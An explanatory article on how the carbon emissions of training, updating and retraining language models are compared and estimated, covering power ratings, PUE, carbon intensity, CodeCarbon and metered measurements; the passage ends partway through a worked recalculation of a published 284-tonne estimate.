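# The carbon cost of repeatedly retraining language models compared with training one large model, and how it is estimated

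## What is being compared when a model is updated or replaced by a larger one?

Training a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, uses a great deal of electricity, and running it uses additional electricity. Generating that electricity usually emits greenhouse gases. Language models also go out of date, since each one learns from text gathered up to a certain day. The developer can then train the same model further on newer text or replace it with a newly trained one. Another option is to train a larger model at the outset and leave it unchanged, hoping that its greater ability will make up for its age. These options use electricity at different times and for different purposes, which makes their emissions harder to compare.

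### Models, tokens and chips

A language model writes by predicting the next token, adding it to the text and predicting again. A token is a unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may handle as "un", "believe" and "able". The model's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine which token it predicts. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly one part of the calculation influences another, and people often say "weights" when they mean all the parameters.

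Training sets the model's parameters. The computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because they perform many calculations at once. Lucie 7B is an open-source model with 7 billion parameters from a French consortium. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that its training covered about 2.3 trillion tokens and took 574,564 GPU-hours over roughly three months. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, so this is equivalent to about 260 GPUs running continuously.

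A model with more parameters generally predicts better. It also needs more arithmetic for every token, both during training and every time somebody uses it afterwards. (Some designs, called mixtures of experts, run only part of the network for each token, which loosens the link between size and cost.)

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. It starts with random weights and produces a model that can continue almost any text. Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of training that then fits the model to one task, such as answering customers or reviewing legal documents. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. It doesn't change the weights, so a model learns nothing from answering questions about this year's news.

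A model's cutoff is the latest date represented in its training data. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested how models answer questions about facts that changed after it. A version of Meta's Llama 2 with a cutoff of September 2022 named Tom Wolf when asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, although Josh Shapiro had taken over in January 2023. Models give outdated answers as fluently and confidently as correct ones. Existing methods that look for signs of uncertainty or error did barely better than chance at spotting them, but a detector that Elbadry and colleagues trained for the purpose did much better.

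A model's knowledge goes out of date unevenly, and it can be out of date even for months that the training data cover. *LibEvoBench* (2026) measured how well models write code for successive versions of software libraries. Scores held steady on the parts of a library that had stayed the same. They fell on the parts that kept changing for models whose training cutoff fell among the versions tested, by 4.8 points across versions released before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it. The likely reason is that little code using the newest versions existed when the models were trained.

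Developers can train on newer text in two ways. Continued training trains the existing weights further on new data. A developer who repeats this every few months builds an update chain, in which each version starts from the previous one's weights. Retraining from scratch starts from random weights and produces a new model, usually from old and new data together. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls continued training "continual pre-training", while *Is It Worth the (Environmental) Cost?* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022), which examined a chain of quarterly updates on Twitter posts, calls it "continuous training".

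Starting from existing weights saves work, but new training can overwrite what the model learned before. Chen and colleagues describe this loss, known as catastrophic forgetting, as the main risk of the method. A common remedy is replay, which mixes older text into each update. In one set-up in *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) devoted half of every monthly update to text from earlier months. The size of an update therefore depends on how much older text it includes as well as how much has happened in the world since the last one.

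A developer can also avoid further training by having the model look up documents when it receives a question. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* that this moves the extra computation to inference, where it is repeated for every request that triggers a search.

### Power, energy and CO2e

Kilowatts and kilowatt-hours have similar names but measure different things. A kilowatt, or 1,000 watts, is a unit of power, the rate at which a device draws electricity at a given moment. A kilowatt-hour is a unit of energy, the amount of electricity the device uses over a period of time. The US Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt bulb that burns for five hours and uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours (0.04 kilowatts × 5 hours). A 20-watt bulb that burns for ten hours uses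 the same amount.

The same arithmetic works for a supercomputer. Lucie 7B's developers trained it on a 1,456-GPU section of Jean Zay, a French public machine. Including storage and cooling, that section uses 10,299 megawatt-hours a year (a megawatt-hour is 1,000 kilowatt-hours), an average of about 1.2 megawatts.

Emissions estimates are given in grams, kilograms or tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e). Power stations and factories emit several greenhouse gases, which absorb different amounts of heat and stay in the air for different lengths of time. CO2e expresses them all as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Understanding Global Warming Potentials* equates a tonne of methane with 27 to 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years, and a tonne of nitrous oxide with 273. The 100-year period is a convention,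 and over 20 years a tonne of methane is equivalent to 81 to 83 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Researchers convert electricity use to CO2e by multiplying kilowatt-hours by the carbon intensity of the supply, which is the grams of CO2e emitted for each kilowatt-hour.

### One newspaper, three plans

Suppose a newspaper wants a model to answer its readers' questions for three years. Under a quarterly plan, it trains a model of 1 billion parameters and updates it by continued training at the start of each later quarter, for a total of eleven updates. Under a yearly plan, it trains a model of the same size from scratch each January, three times in all. Under a third plan, it trains a single model of 7 billion parameters and leaves it unchanged for all three years.

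| Plan | First training | Later training | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, updated quarterly | One small-model run | Eleven updates, each a shorter run on new text and often some old text | Lower emissions per request |
| Small model, retrained yearly | One small-model run | Two full runs, each on more text than the last | Lower emissions per request |
| Larger model, trained once | One larger run | None | Higher emissions per request |

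The comparison in the table is simplified. Every new version needs its own fine-tuning and testing before readers can use it, so the quarterly plan repeats that work eleven times. Every plan also needs development compute, the computation used for experiments, tuning and failed runs before a successful one, and it is hard to predict how much of it an update will need compared with a new model. All the plans also use up part of the working life of chips whose manufacture caused emissions.

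A larger model takes more electricity than a small one to train and to answer each request, and it saves electricity only by avoiding later training. It therefore has the lowest total emissions only if the updates or retraining runs it avoids would have emitted more than its extra training and use combined. This is possible for a newspaper with few readers and heavy updates, but much less likely for a model that handles millions of requests a day.

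### Boundary, period and quality

That reasoning assumes that the newspaper trains the larger model itself. If it downloads one that another organisation has already trained, whether the original training counts depends on the system boundary, the list of activities whose emissions a figure includes. The choice of boundary alone can determine which option has the lower estimated emissions.

GHG Protocol's *Product Life Cycle Accounting and Reporting Standard*, a rulebook for calculating the carbon footprints of goods and services, describes two approaches. An attributional count covers the processes along a product's life cycle, so the newspaper would take on a share of the emissions from training the model it downloaded. A consequential count includes only what changes because of a change in demand. Since the model has already been trained, the newspaper would add close to nothing, unless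 downloads like its own encourage developers to train more models. The standard follows the attributional approach but notes that the consequential one can help with public policy decisions. Either seems defensible for the newspaper, but a comparison is skewed if it counts the original training for one plan and leaves it out for another.

The footprint of a single training run depends on what is counted. Léobet and colleagues count electricity for computing, storage and cooling, plus a share of the emissions from manufacturing the equipment. They leave out the building, the staff and all inference. Counted this way, training Lucie 7B emitted 21.1 tonnes of CO2e. Manufacturing, together with small amounts for leaking refrigerant and emergency diesel, made up just under half of the yearly footprint of the section of the Jean Zay supercomputer used for the training, so counting only electricity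 would have given about 11 tonnes for the same run. Meta's figure for Llama 2 7B, a model of similar size, is about 31 tonnes. That figure leaves out manufacturing and reflects an American grid, older chips and a different quantity of training text. Léobet and colleagues decline to draw any conclusion about efficiency from comparing the two models.

Formal standards allow such differences. The GHG Protocol does not require companies to count capital goods or research and development. On a plain reading, a developer could comply and still omit both the manufacture of its chips and its development compute. Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* announces a newer, AI-specific standard with two scores. The "provider" score covers development and training, and the "consumer" score covers inference and monitoring. The split matches what each party can control, but the newspaper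 would need both scores to choose a plan, because the provider score omits the larger model's heavier daily use and the consumer score omits the eleven updates.

The period over which emissions are counted matters because the plans produce them at different times. After two months, the quarterly and yearly plans have the same total, since each has trained one small model, while the larger model has the highest total. By the end of the third year, the quarterly plan has added eleven updates and the yearly plan two more runs. An analyst who stops counting in December, just before a scheduled retraining, will find lower emissions for the yearly plan than one who stops in February.

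A longer period also spreads the training emissions over more requests. Fernandez and colleagues divide the emissions from experiments and training by the number of requests the model answers in its lifetime. In their example, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2, emissions per request depended heavily on the number of requests until it reached tens of billions. Developers have to guess this number in advance, and past experience may not help much. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) found that how long researchers keep using a model depends overwhelmingly on its year of release and only marginally on its size and design. *Wasted large language models* (2026) calls for better data on how long models last, how much people use them and when that use declines.

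The comparison also has to specify how good the answers must be. Carbon accountants do this with a functional unit, which states what service a product delivers, how much of it, for how long and to what standard. The GHG Protocol gives the example of Ecolab, a cleaning company, whose unit for a dishwashing system was clean and sanitized dishes in a typical food service facility for one year. *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving* (2025) applies the idea to inference, and compares the emissions of tokens from different models only under the same performance and quality constraints.

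The newspaper's unit might be answering 10,000 readers' questions a day for three years, with nine in ten answers correct. Whether a model meets that standard depends on what readers ask. If they mostly ask about grammar or history, the larger model may meet it for all three years, and the small ones may never meet it. If they ask who won last week's election, the unchanged model will fail within months, whatever its size, and the model updated quarterly will also fail on anything that happened since its last update. A plan that misses the standard is excluded from the comparison, however low its emissions, but it may qualify if the standard is lowered to eight in ten.

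## How is an emissions estimate calculated?

An analyst who has fixed the boundary, the period and the standard of answers still needs a figure for each training run. A physical power meter on every server would give the most reliable one, but meters are hard to install across a large data centre, as Pathania, Bamby and colleagues (2025), in *Calculating Software's Energy Use and Carbon Emissions*, point out. Most analysts multiply five factors instead:

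emissions = chip-hours × power per chip × server overhead × PUE × carbon intensity

With power in kilowatts, the first four factors give kilowatt-hours of electricity, and carbon intensity turns those into grams of CO2e.

### The five factors

*Mapping the Schedule × Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (Thomassen, 2026) gives a value for every factor in its emissions estimate, which covers 1,345 short training runs on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona.

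Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. A supercomputer's job-scheduling software logs them, and Thomassen took a total of 2,020 from that log. The separate phases in the paper add up to only about 1,910, so even a logged figure can be a few percent off. Someone without the log can use the running time in a published paper, or work it out from the sizes of the model and its training text.

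Power per chip is harder to know. Software can measure it during the run, but many estimates use the chip's power rating, or TDP, which is the manufacturer's figure for the heat that the cooling must handle. Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, so the rating roughly matches its draw at full load. NVIDIA rates its H100 chip at 700 watts. Thomassen assumed 600 because long training runs typically draw 80 to 90% of the rating. Using the full 700 would have raised the final result by a sixth.

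Server overhead is the power used by the ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and networking around the GPUs. Thomassen added 30% for it, a figure from earlier research. Another method is to add up the power ratings of the other parts. Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, a family of Arabic language models, counted 400 watts for each GPU and 70 watts for its share of the CPUs, an overhead of 17.5% that excludes memory and networking. Many estimates omit server overhead entirely.

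PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At MareNostrum's design target of 1.08, every 100 kilowatt-hours of computing would need another 8 for cooling and other services. Lakim and colleagues used 1.5 for their own data centre in the United Arab Emirates and cited a world average of about 1.8. If the operator publishes no figure, analysts use an average or leave the factor at 1.0, which omits the energy used for cooling and other services.

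Carbon intensity depends on where and when the chips ran. Thomassen used Spain's 2025 figure of 132 grams per kilowatt-hour, from the data company Electricity Maps. If the location is unknown, estimates commonly use a world average of 475 grams. The same place can also have several kinds of grid figure, which can differ widely.

Thomassen's electricity use is therefore 2,020 × 0.6 × 1.3 × 1.08 = 1,702 kilowatt-hours, and the emissions are 1,702 × 132 grams, or about 225 kilograms. Because the factors are multiplied, a percentage error in one causes the same percentage error in the result, and errors in the same direction compound. If all five factors were 10% too low, the total would be 41% too low.

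### One quarterly update of a Twitter model

Most of the inputs to an emissions estimate are missing for the chain of quarterly Twitter updates that Attanasio and colleagues examined. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) built the chain from RoBERTa-base, an open model with about 110 million parameters. They first trained it further on 90 million tweets from before 2020, then updated it every three months with 4.2 million new ones. The first stage took "around fifteen days on 8 NVIDIA V100 GPUs".

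Attanasio and colleagues put each update at 134.4 hours on a single V100. They don't show how they got there, but scaling the first stage down by the number of tweets gives exactly that figure:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 15 days × 24 hours × 8 chips | 2,880 chip-hours |
| One update | 2,880 × 4.2 million ÷ 90 million | 134.4 chip-hours |
| Electricity | 134.4 hours × 0.3 kilowatts | 40.32 kilowatt-hours |
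| Emissions | 40.32 × 153 grams | 6.17 kilograms |

The second step assumes that an update takes as long per tweet as the first stage did, which may not be true. Loureiro and colleagues stopped training when the model no longer improved on tweets they had set aside, so the number of passes through the data could differ between updates. Attanasio and colleagues also don't apply the scaling consistently. The last update in their chain used 15 million tweets, which would scale to 22.0 kilograms, but their running total rises by 18.51 kilograms, exactly three times the estimate for an ordinary update.

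The 300-watt figure is also uncertain. Attanasio and colleagues assumed the version of the V100 that plugs into a standard PCIe slot. NVIDIA lists a maximum of 250 watts for that version and 300 for the SXM2 version, although the hardware database TechPowerUp lists 300 for the PCIe card too. Loureiro and colleagues don't specify which version of the V100 they used, so 300 watts may well be right for their chips. At 250 watts, the update would have emitted 5.1 kilograms.

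The calculation omits server overhead and PUE, which is the same as setting both multipliers to 1. With Thomassen's 30% overhead and PUE of 1.08, the estimate rises to 8.7 kilograms. Keeping that overhead but using a PUE of 1.5 gives 12.0 kilograms, nearly double the original estimate.

The carbon intensity of 153 grams is based on the assumption that the chips were on private premises in the United Kingdom. This is plausible, since Cardiff University was one of the institutions behind the models, but the others were in Portugal and California. Even if the chips were in the UK, the other uncertainties leave a range of roughly 5 to 12 kilograms. Reporting the estimate to two decimal places is therefore far too precise, especially when the duration is given only as "around fifteen days".

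### A static estimate: the ML Emissions Calculator

The Twitter figure is a static estimate, which multiplies running time by a fixed power value. *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) introduced the ML Emissions Calculator, a web page that does the same arithmetic. The user enters the type of chip, the hours it ran, and the cloud provider and region. The calculator looks up the chip's power rating and multiplies it by the hours and by a stored carbon intensity for the region.

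The calculator also stores how much of its emissions each cloud provider offsets, for instance by buying renewable energy certificates. It produces a paragraph for a research paper, using a template on its website, ML CO2 Impact, with blanks for the hours, the hardware, its power rating, the total emissions and the percentage offset. Lacoste and colleagues discuss PUE in their paper but do not list it among the variables for the calculation.

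This method requires so little information that an outsider can apply it to someone else's model years later. However, it doesn't account for whether the chips were working hard or waiting for data, and its stored values may be old. The table published with the calculator gives 623 grams per kilowatt-hour for London, and its sources include a compilation from 2011. At that rate, the Twitter update's 40.32 kilowatt-hours would produce 25.1 kilograms, four times what Attanasio and colleagues estimated for the same electricity in the same country.

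Lacoste and colleagues call their calculator's result an approximation, and the calculator has had little upkeep since. *Machine Learning's CO2 Impact*, the page by Lacoste, Luccioni and Schmidt that hosts the code, describes it as "passively maintained", with no active updates to the data or code. In December 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, dated the last code change to November 2024. Because the calculator has no numbered releases, a paper that uses it should state the power rating and carbon intensity behind the result so that readers can check or update them.

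### A dynamic estimate: CodeCarbon

CodeCarbon is a free software package that a developer runs alongside the training program. Its makers released the current version, 3.3.3, on 22 November and have released a new version roughly every month this year (CodeCarbon, 2026).

According to CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, the package finds the power draw of the GPUs, CPUs and memory every 15 seconds, multiplies each figure by the length of the interval, and adds up the results over the whole run. It then applies a carbon intensity and, if the user has supplied one, a PUE. The Twitter update, at 134.4 chip-hours, would have taken 16.8 hours on eight chips, or about 4,000 CodeCarbon intervals. If the GPUs had spent an hour waiting for data, CodeCarbon's estimate would have reflected their lower draw, whereas a static estimate would have counted that hour at full power.

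CodeCarbon's "dynamic" estimates combine measurements with assumptions. GPU figures come from the chip's own sensors, read through NVIDIA or AMD software. CPU figures come from energy counters built into the processor, when CodeCarbon has permission to read them. Memory usually has no counter, so CodeCarbon estimates the number of memory modules from the total capacity and assigns each about 5 watts. The default power usage effectiveness (PUE) is 1.0, so the result leaves out cooling unless the user changes that value.

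Pathania and colleagues note that most cloud machines block access to the CPU's counters. CodeCarbon then looks up the processor's power rating and scales it by how busy the processor is, normally with this formula:

power = rating × (0.1 + 0.9 × load³)

A 200-watt processor at half load would count as 42.5 watts. If the processor model isn't on the package's list, CodeCarbon assumes 4 watts for each thread (each stream of instructions the processor can handle at once). If it can't identify the processor at all, it assumes 85 watts. The curve has no published source, according to the documentation. CodeCarbon's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that estimates made this way were between 60% below and 190% above the counters' readings on the machines tested.

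CodeCarbon has no fallback for GPUs, so if it can't read them, it leaves them out. In the servers used for Noor, where each GPU accounts for 400 of every 470 watts, that would omit about 85% of the electricity. CodeCarbon can also overestimate electricity use on a shared machine, because it attributes a GPU's whole draw to the user's program even if someone else's job is running on the same GPU.

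CodeCarbon uses the carbon intensity entered by the user, if there is one. Otherwise it tries, in order, stored data for the cloud region, live data from Electricity Maps (which requires an access key), a regional or national average, and the world average of 475 grams per kilowatt-hour. The saved results don't record which of these it used. For the Twitter update, the world average would have given 19.2 kilograms instead of 6.17. A developer can avoid these substitutions by entering the carbon intensity by hand.

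The estimate also depends on the version of CodeCarbon. Eimler, Erle and colleagues write in *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026) that CodeCarbon assumes half of the power rating when it can't take a reading. In the current version, this applies only to CPUs, and only when a component that normally comes with the package is missing. Version 2 estimated memory power at 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes, or 384 watts for a server with a terabyte of memory. The current method gives 38 watts for a typical server of that size. Two papers that both cite CodeCarbon could therefore report quite different energy use for identical runs.

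Sometimes it isn't clear which tool produced a figure. Attanasio and colleagues put the emissions of their experiments at 17.18 kilograms and credit CodeCarbon, but the paper they cite for it introduced the ML Emissions Calculator, so a reader can't tell whether the estimate was static or dynamic.

For a dynamic estimate, the developer also has to start the software before the run. MareNostrum 5 has a system that measures the energy each job uses, but Thomassen made a static estimate because the runs had already finished. Thomassen recommends recording these measurements in future work.

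### Estimating from parameters and tokens

Developers often publish a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, but not the chip-hours. An analyst can then estimate the amount of arithmetic and divide it by the speed of the chips:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An operation here is one multiplication or addition. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. (In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters active for each token count.)

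Suppose the newspaper updates its 1-billion-parameter model on 2 billion tokens, half of them from older text to prevent forgetting. The update needs about 6 × 1 billion × 2 billion operations, or 12 billion billion. Lakim and colleagues achieved about 100 trillion useful operations per second on each NVIDIA A100 GPU. One GPU would therefore need 120,000 seconds, or 33.3 hours. With their 470 watts per GPU and PUE of 1.5, the update would use 23.5 kilowatt-hours. At the 153 grams per kilowatt-hour assumed for the Twitter model, it would emit 3.6 kilograms.

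The same method works for much larger runs. The biggest Noor model has 13 billion parameters and a planned training set of 150 billion tokens. Lakim and colleagues calculated that training it would take about 33,000 chip-hours and 22.9 megawatt-hours. At their figure of 600 grams per kilowatt-hour for the Emirati grid, that comes to 13.7 tonnes of emissions.

The estimate has to use the speed the chips achieved on useful work. Lakim and colleagues note that their hardware performed about 150 trillion operations per second, but only 100 trillion of them counted towards training the model. Using the higher number would have cut the estimated hours by a third. A manufacturer's advertised peak can be even further from what a chip achieves in practice.

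The token count can also cause errors, because it has to include every repetition of the data. The Twitter update can be used to check this, since it has a separate estimate based on running time. If an average tweet has 40 tokens, 4.2 million tweets contain 168 million. One pass through them with a model of 110 million parameters takes about 110 million billion operations. NVIDIA gives the PCIe V100 a peak of 112 trillion operations per second. At a quarter of that speed, the chip would finish in a little over an hour, compared with 134.4 hours in the running-time estimate.

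Part of the gap probably comes from repeated passes through the tweets. The developers may also have padded short tweets to a standard length, which makes the chip process empty positions, or used a slower, more precise form of arithmetic. The reported 134.4 hours could still be correct, and a reported running time is the better starting point because it already includes all these effects. Someone who knew only the number of parameters and tweets could have underestimated the update's emissions by a factor of more than 100.

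## How accurate are power ratings and software trackers?

The 300 watts in the estimate for the Twitter update is assumed, like the power figure in most static estimates. A researcher can check such a figure by running a job with a physical meter attached. Fischer (2025) checked both the ML Emissions Calculator's method and CodeCarbon this way in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*.

### A test at the wall socket

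Fischer plugged a workstation into a cheap household energy meter and pointed a camera at its display. The workstation had one NVIDIA RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. It ran 50 trained models, 30 image classifiers and 20 language models, with between 2 million and 23 billion parameters. Each image classifier ran for two minutes, and each language model answered prompts for 15 minutes. Fischer ran every test three times and averaged the results.

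The static estimate assumed 300 watts, the ML Emissions Calculator's figure for the card. Its errors ranged from about 40% too low to 40% too high. It was too high for small models, which didn't fully use the card, and too low for large models, which drew more power. The whole machine drew 534 watts with the most demanding model. The estimate was close for mid-sized models only because they happened to draw about 300 watts.

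CodeCarbon tracked the differences between models better, but its readings were always 20 to 30% below the meter's. It covers the GPU, CPU and memory, while the meter also measures the fans, other components and the energy the power supply loses as heat. Eimler and colleagues cite a separate test by Kocher and colleagues that found a shortfall of about 20%. Because the error always goes in the same direction, it is fairly easy to correct. On a workstation like Fischer's, adding a third to CodeCarbon's figure would bring most results close to the meter's.

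Both methods did worse when Fischer switched the GPU off and ran the image models on the CPU. Nearly all the errors grew more than tenfold, and in the worst case CodeCarbon's error rose from 12 to 5,225 watt-seconds per 1,000 images. These are absolute errors, and a CPU usually takes much longer to classify the same images, so the percentage errors probably grew far less.

Fischer tested inference on one machine, not training on a cluster. In a data centre, software trackers don't measure equipment such as network switches and cooling plant, so the shortfall could be much larger than 30%. A household meter wouldn't work there either, so Fischer suggests metering the individual outlets of the power distribution units that feed the servers.

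### Metered servers in data centres

Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured the power drawn by a server with eight H100 chips while training an image classifier and a 13-billion-parameter language model. The manufacturer rates the server at 10.2 kilowatts. It drew at most about 8.4 kilowatts, 18% less than its rating, even with the GPUs almost fully occupied.

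Because measurements of one server can't show what happens when hundreds of chips work together, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy Estimation* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) also uses readings that a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud, published for a set of industry benchmarks. In the largest job, 64 servers training a GPT-3-sized model (175 billion parameters) averaged 7.67 kilowatts each, 75% of their rating. No job in the collection averaged more than 76%. Newkirk and colleagues put the error of rating-based estimates at 27 to 37%, compared with about 11% for a formula they fitted to the amount of arithmetic per server.

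Some jobs drew far less power. One image classifier processed its data in small batches, which left the GPUs only 36% busy, and its server averaged 4.6 kilowatts, compared with 1.8 kilowatts for an idle server.

In the same data, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to a set quality took 3.4 kilowatt-hours on one server, 5.4 on eight and 12.1 on 64. The 64 servers finished in about two minutes. A quarterly update can also be a short job, so its footprint may depend on how many servers the developer uses. An estimate based on parameters and tokens would miss this.

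Static calculators have both underestimated and overestimated the emissions of large training runs. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, compared two calculators' results with emissions calculated from measured power. The ML Emissions Calculator's results ranged from 0.53 to 1.64 times the measurement-based figures, and Green Algorithms' results ranged from 0.91 to 2.42 times. Part of the difference comes from the carbon intensities the calculators use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the error in their power estimates.

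### One H100 for one hour

A server rating of 10.2 kilowatts is too high, but many estimates use only the chip's rating, which leaves out the rest of the server. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle tried to account for everything when it developed Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) describes recording each GPU's power more than once a second and multiplying it by two factors.

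The first factor, 1.74, covers the rest of the server and the other computing equipment. The research group Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying 1.53 for the parts inside the server, such as CPUs and storage, by 1.14 for those outside it, such as network switches. The second factor is a PUE of 1.2, which the data centre's operator supplied.

At the H100's 700-watt rating, a static estimate gives 0.70 kilowatt-hours for one chip running for one hour. During most of Olmo 3's training the chips drew about 600 watts, which leads to a much higher figure:

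0.6 kilowatts × 1.74 × 1.2 = 1.25 kilowatt-hours

The rating overstates the chip's own draw by a sixth but understates the facility's electricity use by 44%, because the chip accounts for less than half of that use. Even a perfect measurement of the GPU alone would understate the facility's use by more, at 0.60.

The 1.74 factor is itself an estimate, which Epoch AI took from NVIDIA's specifications for the GB200, a newer system than the H100, running at its peak. It can be checked against the metered servers. Power use in the GPT-3-sized run was 7.67 kilowatts per server, or 0.96 kilowatts per GPU, including a share of the network between servers. Olmo 3's method gives 1.04 kilowatts for a 600-watt chip before cooling. The factor may therefore be a little high for H100s, but the two figures are within 10% of each other.

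| Basis of the estimate | Calculation | Kilowatt-hours per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rating alone | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Metered server, with cooling | 7.67 ÷ 8 × 1.2 | 1.15 |
| Measured chip, with Olmo 3's factors | 0.6 × 1.74 × 1.2 | 1.25 |
| Server rating, with cooling | 10.2 ÷ 8 × 1.2 | 1.53 |

The true figure for a busy H100 in a data centre like Olmo 3's is probably between the two middle rows. Thomassen's 30% allowance for server overhead looks low. If the chips in the GPT-3-sized run drew 600 watts, the equipment around them added about 60%.

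Meta's reports on its Llama models belong in the first row. Morrison and colleagues note that all three assumed the GPUs drew their full rated power throughout training, and Newkirk and colleagues describe the calculation as chip rating multiplied by GPU-hours. Lowering Meta's figures on the grounds that ratings are too high would probably make them less accurate for a model trained on H100s, because the rated figure of 0.70 is already a third below what Olmo 3's method gives before cooling is added.

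Published energy totals don't always match the stated method. Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, say they multiply chip ratings by a PUE of 1.3. For the A100, rated at 400 watts, that gives 0.52 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour. But their total for about 2,240 A100s over 90 days, 3,271 megawatt-hours, works out to 0.68, as if they had applied the 1.3 twice. They don't explain the extra 30%, but their formula labels the rating "adjusted", so it may be an allowance for the rest of the server.

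The gap between rated and actual power also depends on the make of chip. Patterson and colleagues give figures that include each chip's share of the server's power. Google's TPU v3, an AI chip rated at 450 watts, drew 245 to 310 watts in four large training runs. NVIDIA's V100, rated at 300 watts, drew 330 watts when OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it.

This makes the 300 watts used for the Twitter update seem more accurate than it did. V100s in two training jobs averaged 325 watts including the server, so 300 watts for the chip alone is only 8% lower. With 325 watts, the same carbon intensity and a PUE between 1.08 and 1.5, the estimate for the update is 7 to 10 kilograms, compared with the earlier 5 to 12. This estimate holds only if the developers kept their chips as busy as those in the two jobs.

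### How power changes from stage to stage

A single power figure is a poor fit for a modern model, because training has several stages that use the chips differently. These are the averages for Olmo 3's H100s:

| Stage | What the chips do | Watts per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Learn to predict general text | 620–649 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Learn from example answers | 560–660 |
| Preference training | Learn from pairs of better and worse answers | 272–361 |
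| Reinforcement learning: generators | Write trial answers | About 600 |
| Reinforcement learning: trainers | Adjust the weights according to how the answers scored | 130–220 |

In reinforcement learning, one group of chips generates answers that a program can check, and another uses the results to improve the model. Generating the answers took about eight times as long as the corresponding training step. The training chips therefore spent around 75% of the time waiting, so an estimate that assumes full rated power would overstate their power draw by a factor of three to five.

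Olmo 3's own method, by contrast, probably underestimates the electricity used for these chips, because it applies the same multiplier of 1.74 to waiting and busy chips. At 130 watts per GPU, the factor of 1.53 for the server gives a total of 199 watts, but the idle server in Newkirk and colleagues' data drew 225 watts per GPU. Fans, memory and CPUs keep using electricity while the GPUs wait, so a multiplier that works at peak load is too small for a half-idle machine.

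The stages most like an update are the ones that continued pretraining on new data. Morrison and colleagues don't list the power each chip drew in these stages, but dividing the energy they report by the chip-hours gives the average. In mid-training, when the models learned from 100 billion tokens of selected text, each chip drew about 500 watts for the 7-billion-parameter model and 670 watts for the 32-billion-parameter one. While the models learned to handle long documents, the averages were about 350 and 540 watts. Chips drew less power for the smaller model in both stages, as they did for small models in Fischer's test.

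Other kinds of model can use much less power. For *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025), Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues trained an image classifier and a weather model on up to 256 GPUs of a German supercomputer and used software to record the power of the GPUs, CPUs and memory. Energy use rose roughly in line with GPU-hours, which supports the basic method of static estimates, but the energy per GPU-hour varied. On A100s, the image classifier used 0.27 to 0.31 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour and the weather model used 0.18 to 0.23. On H100s, the weather model used 0.26 to 0.28, less than half of what Olmo 3's chips drew in pretraining, even though the weather model's figure includes the CPUs.

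Using very few chips can be wasteful too. Huber and colleagues trained the image classifier on one GPU of a four-GPU server while both of its CPUs stayed active. The CPUs used 18.9 kilowatt-hours, about half the total. On all four GPUs, the job finished sooner and the CPUs used 6.7 kilowatt-hours. An energy estimate for a small update that runs on one GPU may therefore need to add much more than usual for server overhead, unless other jobs share the machine.

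### The 284-tonne estimate

Power ratings had little to do with the best-known overestimate in this field, which comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). Strubell and her colleagues trained several language models for up to a day each while software sampled the power draw of the GPUs, CPUs and memory. They multiplied the average power draw by the full training time that each model's developers had reported, then by a PUE of 1.58 and the average carbon intensity of American electricity. For Transformer (big), a translation model, this gave 192 pounds (87 kilograms) of CO2e.

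Strubell and colleagues' highest emissions estimate was 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), about five times their figure for an average car over its lifetime, including fuel. It was for a neural architecture search that Google researchers had used to find a model design called the Evolved Transformer. In such a search, a computer tries out thousands of designs to find a better one.

The Google researchers had reported that the search took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that every step trained Transformer (big) on eight P100 GPUs, which takes 84 hours for 300,000 steps:

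979 million ÷ 300,000 × 84 hours × 8 chips = 2.19 million chip-hours

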